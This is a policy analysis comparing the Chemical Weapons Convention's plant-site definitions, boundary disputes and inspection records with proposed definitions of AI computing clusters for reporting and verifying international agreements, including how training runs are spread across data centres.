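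If the inspectors find drums of thiodiglycol in the ink division's warehouse with labels addressed to the resin division, they can ask to look round the warehouse and see its records. The resin building is outside the declared site, so they have no right to enter it on a routine inspection. They can only ask for an explanation, and report the matter if the explanation is poor. If the group had declared the whole complex as one site, the inspectors could have asked to enter the resin building too.

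Governments differ over who judges such a request:

- **United States:** A company that consents to an inspection agrees to open any area that the inspectors need for their mission. The senior American official present decides whether each request is reasonable. This rule is the same for every class of chemical, so it does not repeat the treaty's distinctions. The official may not release technology covered by American arms export rules without government authorisation.
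- **India:** The escorts compare a request at a Schedule 2 site with the OPCW's model facility agreement and the rules on managed access. At other sites they negotiate, and have to consider the company's concerns about confidentiality.
- **United Kingdom:** Officials advise companies to give inspectors "full and unimpeded access" to the areas they wish to visit, subject to confidentiality. They mention disused plants, fire stations and security offices among the places that inspectors typically ask to see.

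The British advice is more generous than the treaty requires. All three are instructions to companies or officials, so they do not show how often anyone has refused a request.

### Disputes over access and boundaries

Inspectors met refusals in the early years. The OPCW's *Consolidated Unclassified Verification Implementation Report* (2003), which covers April 1997 to the end of 2002, counts 198 inspections of Schedule 2 sites. Eleven of them, in four countries, led to 15 uncertainties. In eight cases the inspectors could not enter other parts of the plant site to check that nobody was making Schedule 1 chemicals. In five they could not see records they thought necessary.

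Two governments had refused access beyond the declared plant because they read the treaty's paragraph on such requests differently. The OPCW reported that it had settled all these matters and that there had been no irreconcilable dispute over access to Schedule 2 sites or their boundaries since mid-2001.

According to the same document, several governments had changed how they declared Schedule 2 sites, and one effect was to narrow inspectors' access. Some now took "one operational control" to refer to relationships such as marketing, sales, finance and legal structure, instead of control over equipment and infrastructure. Under that reading, a works once declared as a single site could become several business units, with only some of them declared.

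The chemical group's complex could count as one site or four, depending on the reading. If one manager runs the steam, the pipes and the gates for the whole complex, a test based on equipment might put all four divisions in one site, while a test based on finance and sales would separate them. The OPCW did not name the governments concerned. The American method relies partly on budgets and profits and partly on who plans production, so it falls between the two tests.

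The absence of disputes after mid-2001 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. If a government declares a smaller site that leaves out a neighbouring building, it can refuse inspectors' requests to see that building without necessarily producing an uncertainty.

In another disagreement, one state left plants below the declaration threshold out of its Schedule 2 site totals. The Secretariat objected that every plant's amount should count towards the total. It also wrote that the thresholds "apply to the plant site". This goes further than its present handbook, under which at least one plant has to exceed the threshold by itself. The state let inspectors into the smaller plants and showed them the records, but did not accept the Secretariat's view.

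#### The edge of a Schedule 1 facility

The longest argument in the 2003 document is about Schedule 1 facilities, where the treaty uses the vaguer word "facility". Some governments included the rooms where staff used up the chemicals in the declared area, and others declared only the place of production, so inspectors had different access at otherwise similar laboratories.

In April 2001 the Secretariat argued for a single approach. Some governments replied that the negotiators had intended inspectors to verify only production, and that work on protection against chemical weapons was outside these rules. Most governments in the consultations seemed to have reservations about the Secretariat's paper, and the Council made no decision.

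Inspectors kept asking to see the rooms where staff used the chemicals. Several governments agreed voluntarily and some refused. At first the inspectors recorded each refusal as an issue requiring further attention. In late 2002 the Secretariat told them to mention refusals in the body of the report instead, because it had received no guidance from members. The number of recorded issues could then fall without any change in access.

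After inspectors' first visits to former chemical weapons factories, ten states amended their declarations, and the changes included the facilities' boundaries and which buildings belonged to them. Those factories are subject to much more intrusive rules than civilian industry, so the amendments are weak evidence of how often chemical companies have had to redraw their sites.

### The American record

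Inspectors did not visit an American company until May 2000 because Congress was slow to pass the necessary law. In its five-year review in February 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security described several disagreements with OPCW teams during the first eighteen months, including over how much access the treaty required.

The Bureau said it had resolved them by introducing comprehensive tours to orient the inspectors and by writing guidance for companies on delineating plants and plant sites. It also thought inspectors had become better at giving reasons for their requests. Several companies had used its method for drawing boundaries and "successfully defended" the result during inspections, which implies that inspectors had challenged at least some of those boundaries. The Bureau did not describe the challenges.

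By February 2006 the United States had hosted 67 inspections and had over 640 declared sites, 97 per cent of which were open to inspection. The Bureau believed it had fully demonstrated compliance at every site. Companies reported an average cost of about $24,000 per inspection, 55 per cent less than the Bureau had expected in 1999. They must still report their costs, including staff time, legal fees and lost production, within 90 days of an inspection.

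More recent figures are available for India, which had 680 declared sites in 2023, according to its National Authority, and had received 383 industry inspections by 18 June 2024. The two countries' records cover different periods, so the table gives yearly figures.

| Country and period | Declared sites | Industry inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2000 to February 2006 | Over 640 | About 12 |
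| India, 2005 | Not given | 3 |
| India, 2023 | 680 | 22 |
| United Kingdom, current average | Not given | About 10 |

India's figure rose mainly because the OPCW shifted its inspections towards DOC sites. DOC sites accounted for none of India's inspections in 2005 and 15 of 22 in 2023. At the 2023 rate, an Indian DOC site would be inspected on average about once every 40 years if the OPCW chose among them evenly.

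The treaty's limit of 20 Schedule 3 and DOC inspections a year also affects India, which received 20 in both 2014 and 2017. Declaring more sites would not have brought it more of these inspections in those years.

#### Whose account this is

Most of this detail comes from governments that host inspections, which have an interest in reporting that the inspections went well. The Bureau both advises companies on their boundaries and defends those boundaries to inspectors. The UK government may well be right that the OPCW regards its cooperation as "first-class" and that most British inspections end without incident, but both claims come from the government rather than from inspectors.

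Inspectors' reports on individual sites are usually confidential. In Britain, the company agrees the classification of the preliminary findings, and India treats the reports as highly protected. The OPCW generally publishes totals without naming the country or site. The OPCW (2012) reported 209 industry inspections in 2011 and no uncertainties. The OPCW (2018) recorded issues requiring further attention at 23 industry inspections in 2017, and judged that every inspection had met its aims. These figures don't show whether anyone questioned a plant site's boundary.

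Inspectors' methods may also keep boundary questions out of the record. In the OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), the Secretariat described its approach as impartial fact-finding and told teams to be flexible about the host's proposals and look for cooperative solutions. An inspector who accepted a reasonable explanation about a site plan would have no boundary question to report.

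Inspectors may also be less ready to argue about company structure than about chemistry. In 2002 all 173 OPCW inspectors were in technical or medical categories, such as industrial chemists, munitions specialists and paramedics. They could tell a reactor from a storage tank without help, but they would have depended heavily on what the company showed them to find out who controlled a budget.

### Inspections of sites that were not declarable

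Some inspectors have travelled to factories that no state needed to declare. The OPCW calls these visits unnecessary inspections and discusses them mainly in connection with DOC sites. Its handbook does not give the number of such visits.

A large proportion of the mistaken declarations came from misreading the rules on chemicals. A company that buys the active ingredient of a pesticide and mixes it into a product may believe that it "produces" the pesticide, but it has nothing to declare because mixing involves no chemical reaction. Other companies have counted polymers towards the 200-tonne threshold. Some have declared inorganic chemicals such as sulfuric acid as PSF chemicals because they contain sulfur. These chemicals contain no carbon, so they cannot be DOCs. The DOC declaration requires so little information that the OPCW often discovers the mistake only when its inspectors arrive.

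Missing updates caused many other wasted visits. Some National Authorities left a closed or shrunken site out of their yearly update, believing that this removed it from the list. The Secretariat took the omission to mean that nothing had changed. In other cases the company had never told its government that production had fallen.

In 2008 the Secretariat recommended that governments replace their whole list of DOC sites every year. Most did so, and by 2022 governments were replacing about 99 per cent of entries annually. The OPCW reports that fewer inspections have been wasted since then because a list had not been updated. This was an easy solution because it did not require anyone to agree on a definition.

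Late declarations remain a problem. By the end of 2024, 88 states had declared facilities or activities for 2023, but only 68 had done so on time (OPCW, 2025). When a declaration for a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site is missing, the Secretariat cannot tell whether output has dropped below the threshold or an official forgot to send the form. It therefore recommends that governments at least list the sites that no longer need to be declared.

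States also make the opposite mistake. Some Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites run for several years before a government identifies and declares them, and sometimes nobody notices the missing declarations until the first inspection. In 2001 the Secretariat began sending governments information from public sources about companies they might have overlooked.

Telling one plant from another is a more common difficulty than drawing the site boundary. The OPCW does not list wrongly drawn site boundaries among the causes of unnecessary inspections, but it describes confusion over how many plants to declare as one of the most common problems with DOC sites. It says much of this confusion comes from mistaking units for plants, and concedes that the treaty's definitions may not match how a particular site's staff think about their equipment. The OPCW's scientific advisers also found inconsistencies in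 how states declare DOC sites. They suggested that the Secretariat visit National Authorities to review how they collect their data, so that it could judge declarations without relying only on factory visits.

To avoid some wasted visits, the United States allows a company to notify the Bureau by 15 December if it expects its DOC output for the year to stay at or below 200 tonnes. The company can use either a special form or an early declaration. If an eligible company does not notify the Bureau, its site remains open to inspection for at least the first 90 days of the following year, even though its output no longer meets the threshold.

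## What AI proposals and rules count as a computing cluster

The Chemical Weapons Convention groups plants into a site by location and operator, whether or not the plants exchange anything. Definitions of AI computing clusters usually start with how the chips are connected, because chips in a large training run have to share results constantly. Some definitions also group chips by location and some by owner, but they rarely require both, as the plant site definition does.

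### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, published in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official gazette, made companies report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. They had to give its location and total computing power. A cluster had to meet three conditions:

- Its machines stood in a single data centre.
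- Data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits (billion bits) a second connected them "transitively". If machine A had such a link to B, and B to C, all three counted together, even without a direct link from A to C.
- In theory, the machines could perform 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips.

The first condition resembles the "local integration" of a plant site. The order had no counterpart to "one operational control", although whoever possessed the cluster had to report it. It also did not define "data centre", so a campus of four buildings could have counted as one data centre or four.

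In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also advises American chemical firms on their plant sites, proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) keeps the order's capacity figure, raises the network speed threshold to more than 300 gigabits a second, and drops the mention of a single data centre from the reporting trigger.

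Suppose a company has three data centres in neighbouring towns, each with 40,000 H100s, and joins them with very fast fibre. Under the order, each data centre counted separately, at about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the company did not have to report them. Under the proposal, the three could count as one cluster of 120,000 chips, with about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which the company would have to report.

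A lawyer could still argue for three clusters. The proposed regulation refers to "data center networking", which might not include fibre between towns, although the Bureau's explanation of the same threshold refers only to "networking". The capacity threshold is also ambiguous because it counts operations without naming a numerical precision. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so the threshold could mean 100,000 chips at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit.

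Companies would have notified the Bureau every quarter of what they had already done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that dropped out of scope would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The OPCW, by contrast, only recommends that governments list the sites that have dropped out.

The Bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time. With so few companies, officials could have settled doubtful cases by telephone, so the vague wording might have done little harm.

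President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A second order that month told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked one. The legal reference site Counsel Stack reproduces the second order in its notes to the US Code. The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized its proposal.

### A cluster of more than 16 chips

The most detailed definition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement, under which states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to put every "covered chip cluster" in a facility that they had declared and opened to monitoring.

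A covered chip cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count together if any one of three things is true:

- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 gigabits a second.
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

This draft covers a company that meets any one of three conditions, whereas the American order covered a company only if it met all three. The draft's capacity threshold is also more than 6,000 times lower than the order's.

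Co-located chips count toward a cluster even if no cable connects them. One of the draft's examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, which hold 24 chips. Two such servers would not be a cluster, because they hold exactly 16 chips and a cluster must have more than 16.

The draft's definition of a covered cluster does not depend on who operates the chips. If two university laboratories in one building each own nine H100s, their state has a covered cluster of 18 chips. Under a rule modelled on the plant site, the laboratories would probably be two sites with nine chips each, and neither would reach the threshold. The draft does not specify how close chips must be to count as co-located, and "in the same building" appears only in the example.

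The commentary explains the 25-gigabit bandwidth threshold by noting that individual internet connections outside data centres are slower. But the definition adds up the bandwidth between machines, so thirty home computers with one-gigabit connections could exceed the threshold together. Read literally, the definition would defeat the aim of leaving ordinary people alone, so the drafters probably meant something narrower.

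The third condition has no minimum speed and depends on how the chips are being used. Twenty people in 20 towns who each lend one H100 to a shared training project would have a covered cluster for as long as they worked together. The plant-site definition does not depend on use in this way, and an inspector could not determine from a map or a wiring diagram how the chips are being used.

#### The version on the book's website

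Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same three conditions and the same 16-chip limit. A footnote describes this as twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe, which would make the book's figure eight chips. Scher and colleagues also mention eight as a possible later limit.

The paper adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. This matters for chips that calculate slowly but have a lot of memory. Nine chips with half the H100's speed and twice its memory would count as only 4.5 H100-equivalents, but their 1,440 gigabytes would exceed the limit.

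The two versions differ in who controls the definition. The website's treaty has a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat, essentially the OPCW's three bodies, and its 15-member council decides most matters by majority. The paper's council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto a change.

In both versions, the Director-General could change the size of a covered cluster immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The OPCW's Director-General has no such power over the definition of a plant site.

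#### What states would declare

Whether a state has a duty to declare depends on the cluster, but the state declares the "facility" that houses it. The chemical treaty works similarly for Schedule 2, where a plant crosses the threshold and the state declares the plant site. The treaty defines both "plant" and "plant site", but the website's list of definitions has no entry for "facility".

The register of clusters would be more informative than a chemical declaration. Within 120 days, each state would list the location, type and number of chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the list at least every 90 days. Before arriving, inspectors would know which chips a state had counted as one cluster, whereas chemical inspectors usually learn the plant site's boundary from the company's opening briefing.

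States would also have to change where some chips are kept. Owners of large data centres could keep them, subject to monitoring, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. If a state's chips were in too many places to monitor, the agreement's technical body could order it to consolidate them. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require companies to merge civilian factories to make inspection easier.

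#### The ban on splitting

A chemical company can lawfully spread its production over five towns and stay below the declaration threshold in each. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, states may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade the rule or to turn a covered cluster into something smaller. If the owner of three eight-chip servers moved one to another town and disconnected it, the remaining 16 chips would fall outside the definition, but the move would violate this ban.

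The ban is harder to apply when the chips were never assembled into a cluster. A company that bought 160 chips and put 16 in each of ten towns from the start has not obviously disaggregated or reassigned anything. It would have a covered cluster if the ten groups worked on one job, but someone would have to find out that they did.

Another article would largely close this gap for new chips by having monitors follow each one from the factory to a declared cluster. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to track. The draft calls for only "reasonable efforts" to monitor their sales and to notice when people gather loose chips into a cluster, and it does not require owners to register these older chips.

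### How much 16 chips can compute

The limit of 16 chips is meant to keep undeclared chips from completing a banned training run in a reasonable time. According to the website, an H100-equivalent performs 990 TFLOP/s, or 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, at 16-bit precision. At that rate, 16 chips running continuously would perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them about two years.

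The draft also has two lower limits. It requires states to report training runs above 10²² FLOP in advance, and it bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. The table compares the largest undeclared set of chips with a data centre of 10,000 H100s, assuming both are fully used.

| Limit | 16 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: report the run in advance | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
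| 10²³ FLOP: ban on post-training | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: ban on training | 2 years | 28 hours |

Scher and colleagues reach the same 7.3 days and two years by a different calculation. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, and 50 per cent use, which cancels that gain. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. The website's rule for counting FLOP uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full. Someone who kept 16 chips fully busy with 8-bit work could therefore reach 10²⁴ FLOP in one year.

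The limit gives the least protection against post-training. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, and many such models are free to download. Sixteen undeclared chips could pass the post-training limit in about ten weeks. The agreement would forbid the run, but nobody would be monitoring the chips.

The paper accepts that 16 undeclared chips could reach 10²² FLOP, but argues that work on this scale probably poses little risk when combined with its proposed ban on research into better training methods. The ban matters because the paper cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year, and concludes that the size of cluster worth monitoring would fall just as quickly. If research continued at that pace, the equivalent of today's 16 chips would be about five after one year and fewer than two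 after two years, and states would then be trying to declare home computers.

Even a threshold of 16 chips may be too low to enforce. According to the paper, states could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but it is unclear whether they could easily find those with 1,000, and the search may become quite difficult below 100. They could search using sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians who build data centres.

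The paper also considers a staged version, in which states declare data centres with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would fit the workload to inspectors' capacity but give states more time to hide chips. The American commentary on the chemical treaty made a related argument against inspecting small quantities.

### Clusters defined by who controls them

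*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, takes the opposite approach to MIRI. It counts a cluster as large if one entity controls all of its chips and their combined capacity matches that of thousands of advanced AI chips, wherever the chips are. This definition keeps the plant site's operator test but drops its place test.

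Under this definition, the company with three data centres in neighbouring towns would have one cluster of 120,000 chips, whatever the speed of its fibre. A company with 500 chips in each of ten countries would have a cluster of 5,000. The chemical treaty has no such company-wide total. The definition would not cover the two university laboratories, since neither controls thousands of chips.

The paper acknowledges that calling scattered chips a cluster is unconventional. It uses the word this way partly to cover hidden clusters and hidden collections of chips in one phrase, so the definition is not proposed treaty wording. It leaves exact thresholds to policymakers, but suggests that verification could start at hundreds of thousands of chips, because the largest developers were already near that scale in 2025. It separates the cluster, which is equipment, from the data centre, the facility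 that houses one or more clusters. This is close to the treaty's distinction between a plant and a plant site.

Organisations would make two kinds of declaration:

- Declarations of ownership would cover large clusters and large scattered collections of chips. A registry of individual chips would help but is not essential.
- Declarations of use would cover what the chips did. They would include model weights (the numbers that a training run adjusts), training data and code.

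The second kind is far more sensitive than a chemical company's yearly tonnage. Under the proposal, verifiers would test it with technology that reveals only whether the rules were followed. Much of this technology still needs to be developed.

They also address the problem that small violations can add up under any threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 chips. A state hides 6,000 chips and secretly uses another 6,000 in a declared data centre for a forbidden run. Each violation is below the threshold, but together they involve 12,000 chips. The suggested solution is a buffer, such as checking for each kind of violation at half the threshold. Inspectors would then look for both violations in this example, since each involves more than 5,000 chips. The chemical thresholds have no such buffer.

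*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, rules on AI development would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. A threshold for each data centre would then work badly on its own, because a developer could keep every data centre below it.

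The Oxford paper does not rely on the size of a site. One scheme it describes would install special verification hardware inside data centres and build a separate data centre, trusted by all sides, to run the checks. According to the paper, rules on computing in data centres could not be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

### Laws that count buildings

The European Union already requires reporting by site. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive makes operators report yearly on data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The EU treats a data centre as a structure or group of structures that houses computers. The rule counts all computing equipment, including a bank's servers as well as AI chips.

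An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts at full load, including its share of the server, so 500 kilowatts would supply roughly 400 H100s, 25 times MIRI's limit. The directive's reports cover matters such as energy and water use, so they would not show whether anyone had trained an AI model. The directive also exempts data centres used exclusively for defence. Still, it shows that governments can require operators to report by building without first defining a computing cluster.

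American policy also defines facilities by electrical load. The White House's *Executive Order Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (July 2025) covers any facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI. The order creates no duty to report, but qualifying projects can get faster permits, so a developer has a reason to present several buildings as one facility. A reporting rule or a ban would give the developer a reason to present them as separate facilities, so a definition that works well for permits might work badly in a treaty.

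The table sets these definitions beside the plant site.

| Text | Shared place | Connection | Shared operator | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant site | Required | Not required | Required | Depends on the chemical |
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | Required: one data centre | Required: over 100 gigabits a second | Not mentioned | 10²⁰ operations a second |
| US reporting proposal, 2024 | Not in the trigger | Required: over 300 gigabits a second | Not mentioned | Over 10²⁰ operations a second |
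| Scher and colleagues | Enough by itself | Enough by itself: over 25 gigabits a second in total, or joint work | Not mentioned | Over 16 H100-equivalents |
| Baker and colleagues | Not required | Not required | Required | Thousands of high-end chips |
| EU energy reporting | Required: a structure or group of structures | Not required | Not part of the definition | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment |
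| US permitting order, 2025 | Required: one facility | Not required | Not part of the definition | Over 100 megawatts of new load for AI |

### Borrowing from the chemical treaty

MIRI's proposal takes several ideas from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its challenge inspections follow the treaty's, and it cites the American laws that put the treaty into effect as a precedent for restricting private industry. Its chemical precedent for requiring chips to be in declared facilities is the 97 factories that made chemical weapons, all of which states had to declare whatever their output. Civilian plant sites are a closer match for data centres, since most of their work is harmless and only some sites cross a threshold.

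*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recommends a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, particularly in how it involves industry. The inspectorate would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and on data that companies volunteer. The recommendation draws on a study of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties, carried out at a research event run by a centre at Uppsala University.

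Inspectors would make routine visits to "top-tier facilities" and would also visit when a member asked or something looked unusual. Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a powerful state or its allies. No state has ever used the OPCW's challenge inspections, which supports this concern.

The paper does not define a facility or a cluster, though its plan would need a definition early. Electricity data are organized by grid connection, export records by buyer, and cloud records by provider or customer. Before a sudden rise in any of these records could trigger an inspection, someone would have to decide which meters, purchases and accounts belonged to the same site.

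## Whether physical closeness can mark out a compute site

Plants belong to one plant site only if they are locally integrated, which American officials take to mean that they stand on one contiguous piece of land. The nearest equivalent for computing is a campus, meaning the data-centre buildings on one property. Under such a rule, two campuses in different states would be two sites even if their chips were always used for the same training run.

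The argument against borrowing the rule has four steps:

1. Chemical plants that work together tend to be neighbours, because materials have to move between them.
2. A rule based on place therefore covers most joint production.
3. Chips can work together at a distance if the network is good enough.
4. A rule based on place may therefore miss joint training.

Recent training runs bear out the claim about chips. The claim about chemical plants is weaker, and the treaty does not rely on it.

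### Chemical firms also work at a distance

Some chemicals are hardly moved, such as phosgene that a plant pipes straight into its next reaction. But firms also truck chemicals between sites and send them to toll manufacturers, and much of the international trade in scheduled chemicals presumably supplies factories abroad. A rule based on location therefore splits a good deal of joint production between separate sites, though it is hard to say how much.

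This does little harm in the chemical treaty, because each step leaves a product that the state can count where it is made. Suppose one plant site makes 250 tonnes of a DOC intermediate a year and trucks it to a second, which turns it into 280 tonnes of solvent. Both exceed the 200-tonne threshold, so the state declares both.

The definition of a plant site doesn't require its plants to cooperate. In practice, local integration marks out an area that inspectors can tour in a day.

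When two campuses share a training run in the usual way, each does part of the computation on its own copy of the model, and both finish with the same weights. An inspector who examined only one campus would find a complete model but only part of the computation that produced it.

### What chips exchange during training

Chips process training data in batches. Each chip takes a slice of the batch and uses it to compute a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust each of the model's weights. The chips must combine their gradients before they update the model together. Mark Russinovich, a senior engineer at Microsoft, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part of this process leaves the rest of the chips idle.

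Developers divide the work in several ways, which need very different amounts of communication:

- **Tensor parallelism** splits single calculations among chips, which then exchange results almost continuously.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips some of the model's layers. Each group passes its results to the next many times per batch.
- **Data parallelism** gives each group a full copy of the model and different data. The groups combine their gradients once per batch.

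*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's largest training runs use tensor parallelism within one zone of a building, pipeline parallelism between zones, and data parallelism between buildings.

A signal takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fibre. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, ordinary training assumes links of hundreds of gigabits a second between chips, with delays of less than ten microseconds. The most communication-heavy work therefore slows down if it is spread over more than a kilometre or two.

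Data parallelism tolerates longer distances because the exchange happens only once per batch. The time it takes is roughly:

exchange time = delay over the network + (bits to exchange ÷ bandwidth)

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters (weights), and each batch takes about five seconds. At 16 bits for each weight, the gradient comes to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, which take 0.19 seconds to cross a link of 6 × 10¹⁵ bits a second. With a network delay of 24 milliseconds, the whole exchange takes about 0.22 seconds. This is less than 5 per cent of the time for a batch, so it would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

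Over a 10-gigabit link, the same exchange would take about 32 hours per batch. Low bandwidth therefore slows the exchange far more than distance does, and a rich company can buy more bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. These figures are rough, because Epoch AI had to extrapolate the batch size from research on smaller runs.

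### Training runs across several data centres

A single training run can be spread across distant data centres. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models in more than one data centre, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Meta used 16,000 chips in one building to train Llama 3 and more than 100,000 in several buildings to train Llama 4. The chipmaker NVIDIA tested a run shared between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind run across four regions of the United States.

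| Run | Chips | Model size | Link between places | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 | Unpublished | Between nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI | 93% of the time went on useful training |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Over 100,000 | Up to 2 trillion parameters | A third to an eighth of full bandwidth | "High" chip utilisation |
| NVIDIA test | 3,072 | 340 billion parameters | About 1,000 km, with a 21-millisecond round trip | Over 96% of single-site speed |
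| Google DeepMind test | Not stated | 12 billion parameters | 2 to 5 gigabits a second | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods |

Google's 93 per cent is weak evidence of how much distance between sites slows training. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 97 per cent for the earlier Gemini 1.0, which Google trained at a smaller scale. But the technical report attributes the lost time to hardware failures and the reconfiguration that followed, both of which would also affect a larger run inside one building. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* noted that it was also unclear how many sites Google had used for the first Gemini model, or how far apart they were.

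Meta's run is better documented. Only 11.3 per cent of its traffic crossed between buildings. Almost all messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside one building. Meta's buildings can be tens of kilometres apart, so a company can already train a model jointly at the largest scale across places that the American reading of local integration would treat as separate sites.

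NVIDIA's test covered a much longer distance with about 3 per cent as many chips. A larger cluster would finish each batch sooner, leaving less time to exchange data without slowing training. The test shows that a distance of 1,000 km need not slow training much, but not that 100,000 chips could manage the same. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the equipment.

DeepMind changed the training method to suit slow links. Separate "islands" of chips train on their own for a while and exchange updates in the background, so none waits for the others. In simulations with eight data centres, this cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. However, the islands' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the team's technical paper, reports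 little sign of this in models of up to nine billion parameters. A model of five billion parameters averaged 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks, against 70.1 per cent with ordinary training. These models are small, so it is still unclear how well the method works for the largest ones.

Google developed the method mainly to improve reliability. In a simulation of frequent failures among 1.2 million chips, eight islands spent 88 per cent of the time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for one tightly coupled system. Companies may therefore start to divide runs this way even when all their chips are on one campus.

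Ordinary training methods still run much more slowly over poor links. Weak connections between regions can make pipeline parallelism take up to 24 times as long, according to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026).

Training over the public internet, by small companies and volunteers who pool their chips, is much further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest such runs used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models at the time. MIRI's draft agreement would require runs of that size to be reported but would not ban them. The compute used in internet training had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest developers, and at those rates it would take five and a half years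 to catch up. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that such networks would gather enough chips to do so this decade.

### Why large computing still has an address

Companies that train across several sites generally do so because one site cannot supply enough electricity. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) reported in November that these limits were pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres. Epoch AI expected companies to keep preferring single large campuses where they could get them, because extra links between sites bring more failures, harder engineering and more permits. It expected companies to split clusters across sites mainly above 10 gigawatts, and even then to use sites of hundreds of megawatts or more.

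Places of that size are hard to overlook. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each rack of up to 72 chips in its Atlanta data centre draws about 140 kilowatts, and a row of racks draws 1,360 kilowatts. One row uses nearly three times the 500 kilowatts at which European operators must start reporting. The heat goes to what Microsoft calls one of the largest chiller plants in the world. Microsoft packs the chips this tightly, on two floors, to shorten the cables between them. The need for fast communication still keeps chips close together within each campus, and that density makes the campus easier to recognise.

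Researchers with no power to inspect have found many of these places. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The other 56 per cent must include smaller or less conspicuous data centres, but some of it may be in large ones that Epoch AI had not yet added.

A single campus can also train large models alone. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimated that the Atlanta campus could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Its effective training speed is about 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, three times the capacity that triggered reporting under the revoked American order. A state that declared computing by place would therefore declare Atlanta whether or not the campus worked with any other. The declaration would omit only that another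 campus had contributed to the same run.

That omission is more serious for medium-sized places, where the shared run may be the only thing that crosses a threshold. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, and they therefore think governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, such a group needs about 6.5 megawatts, which is substantial but far less than Atlanta needs.

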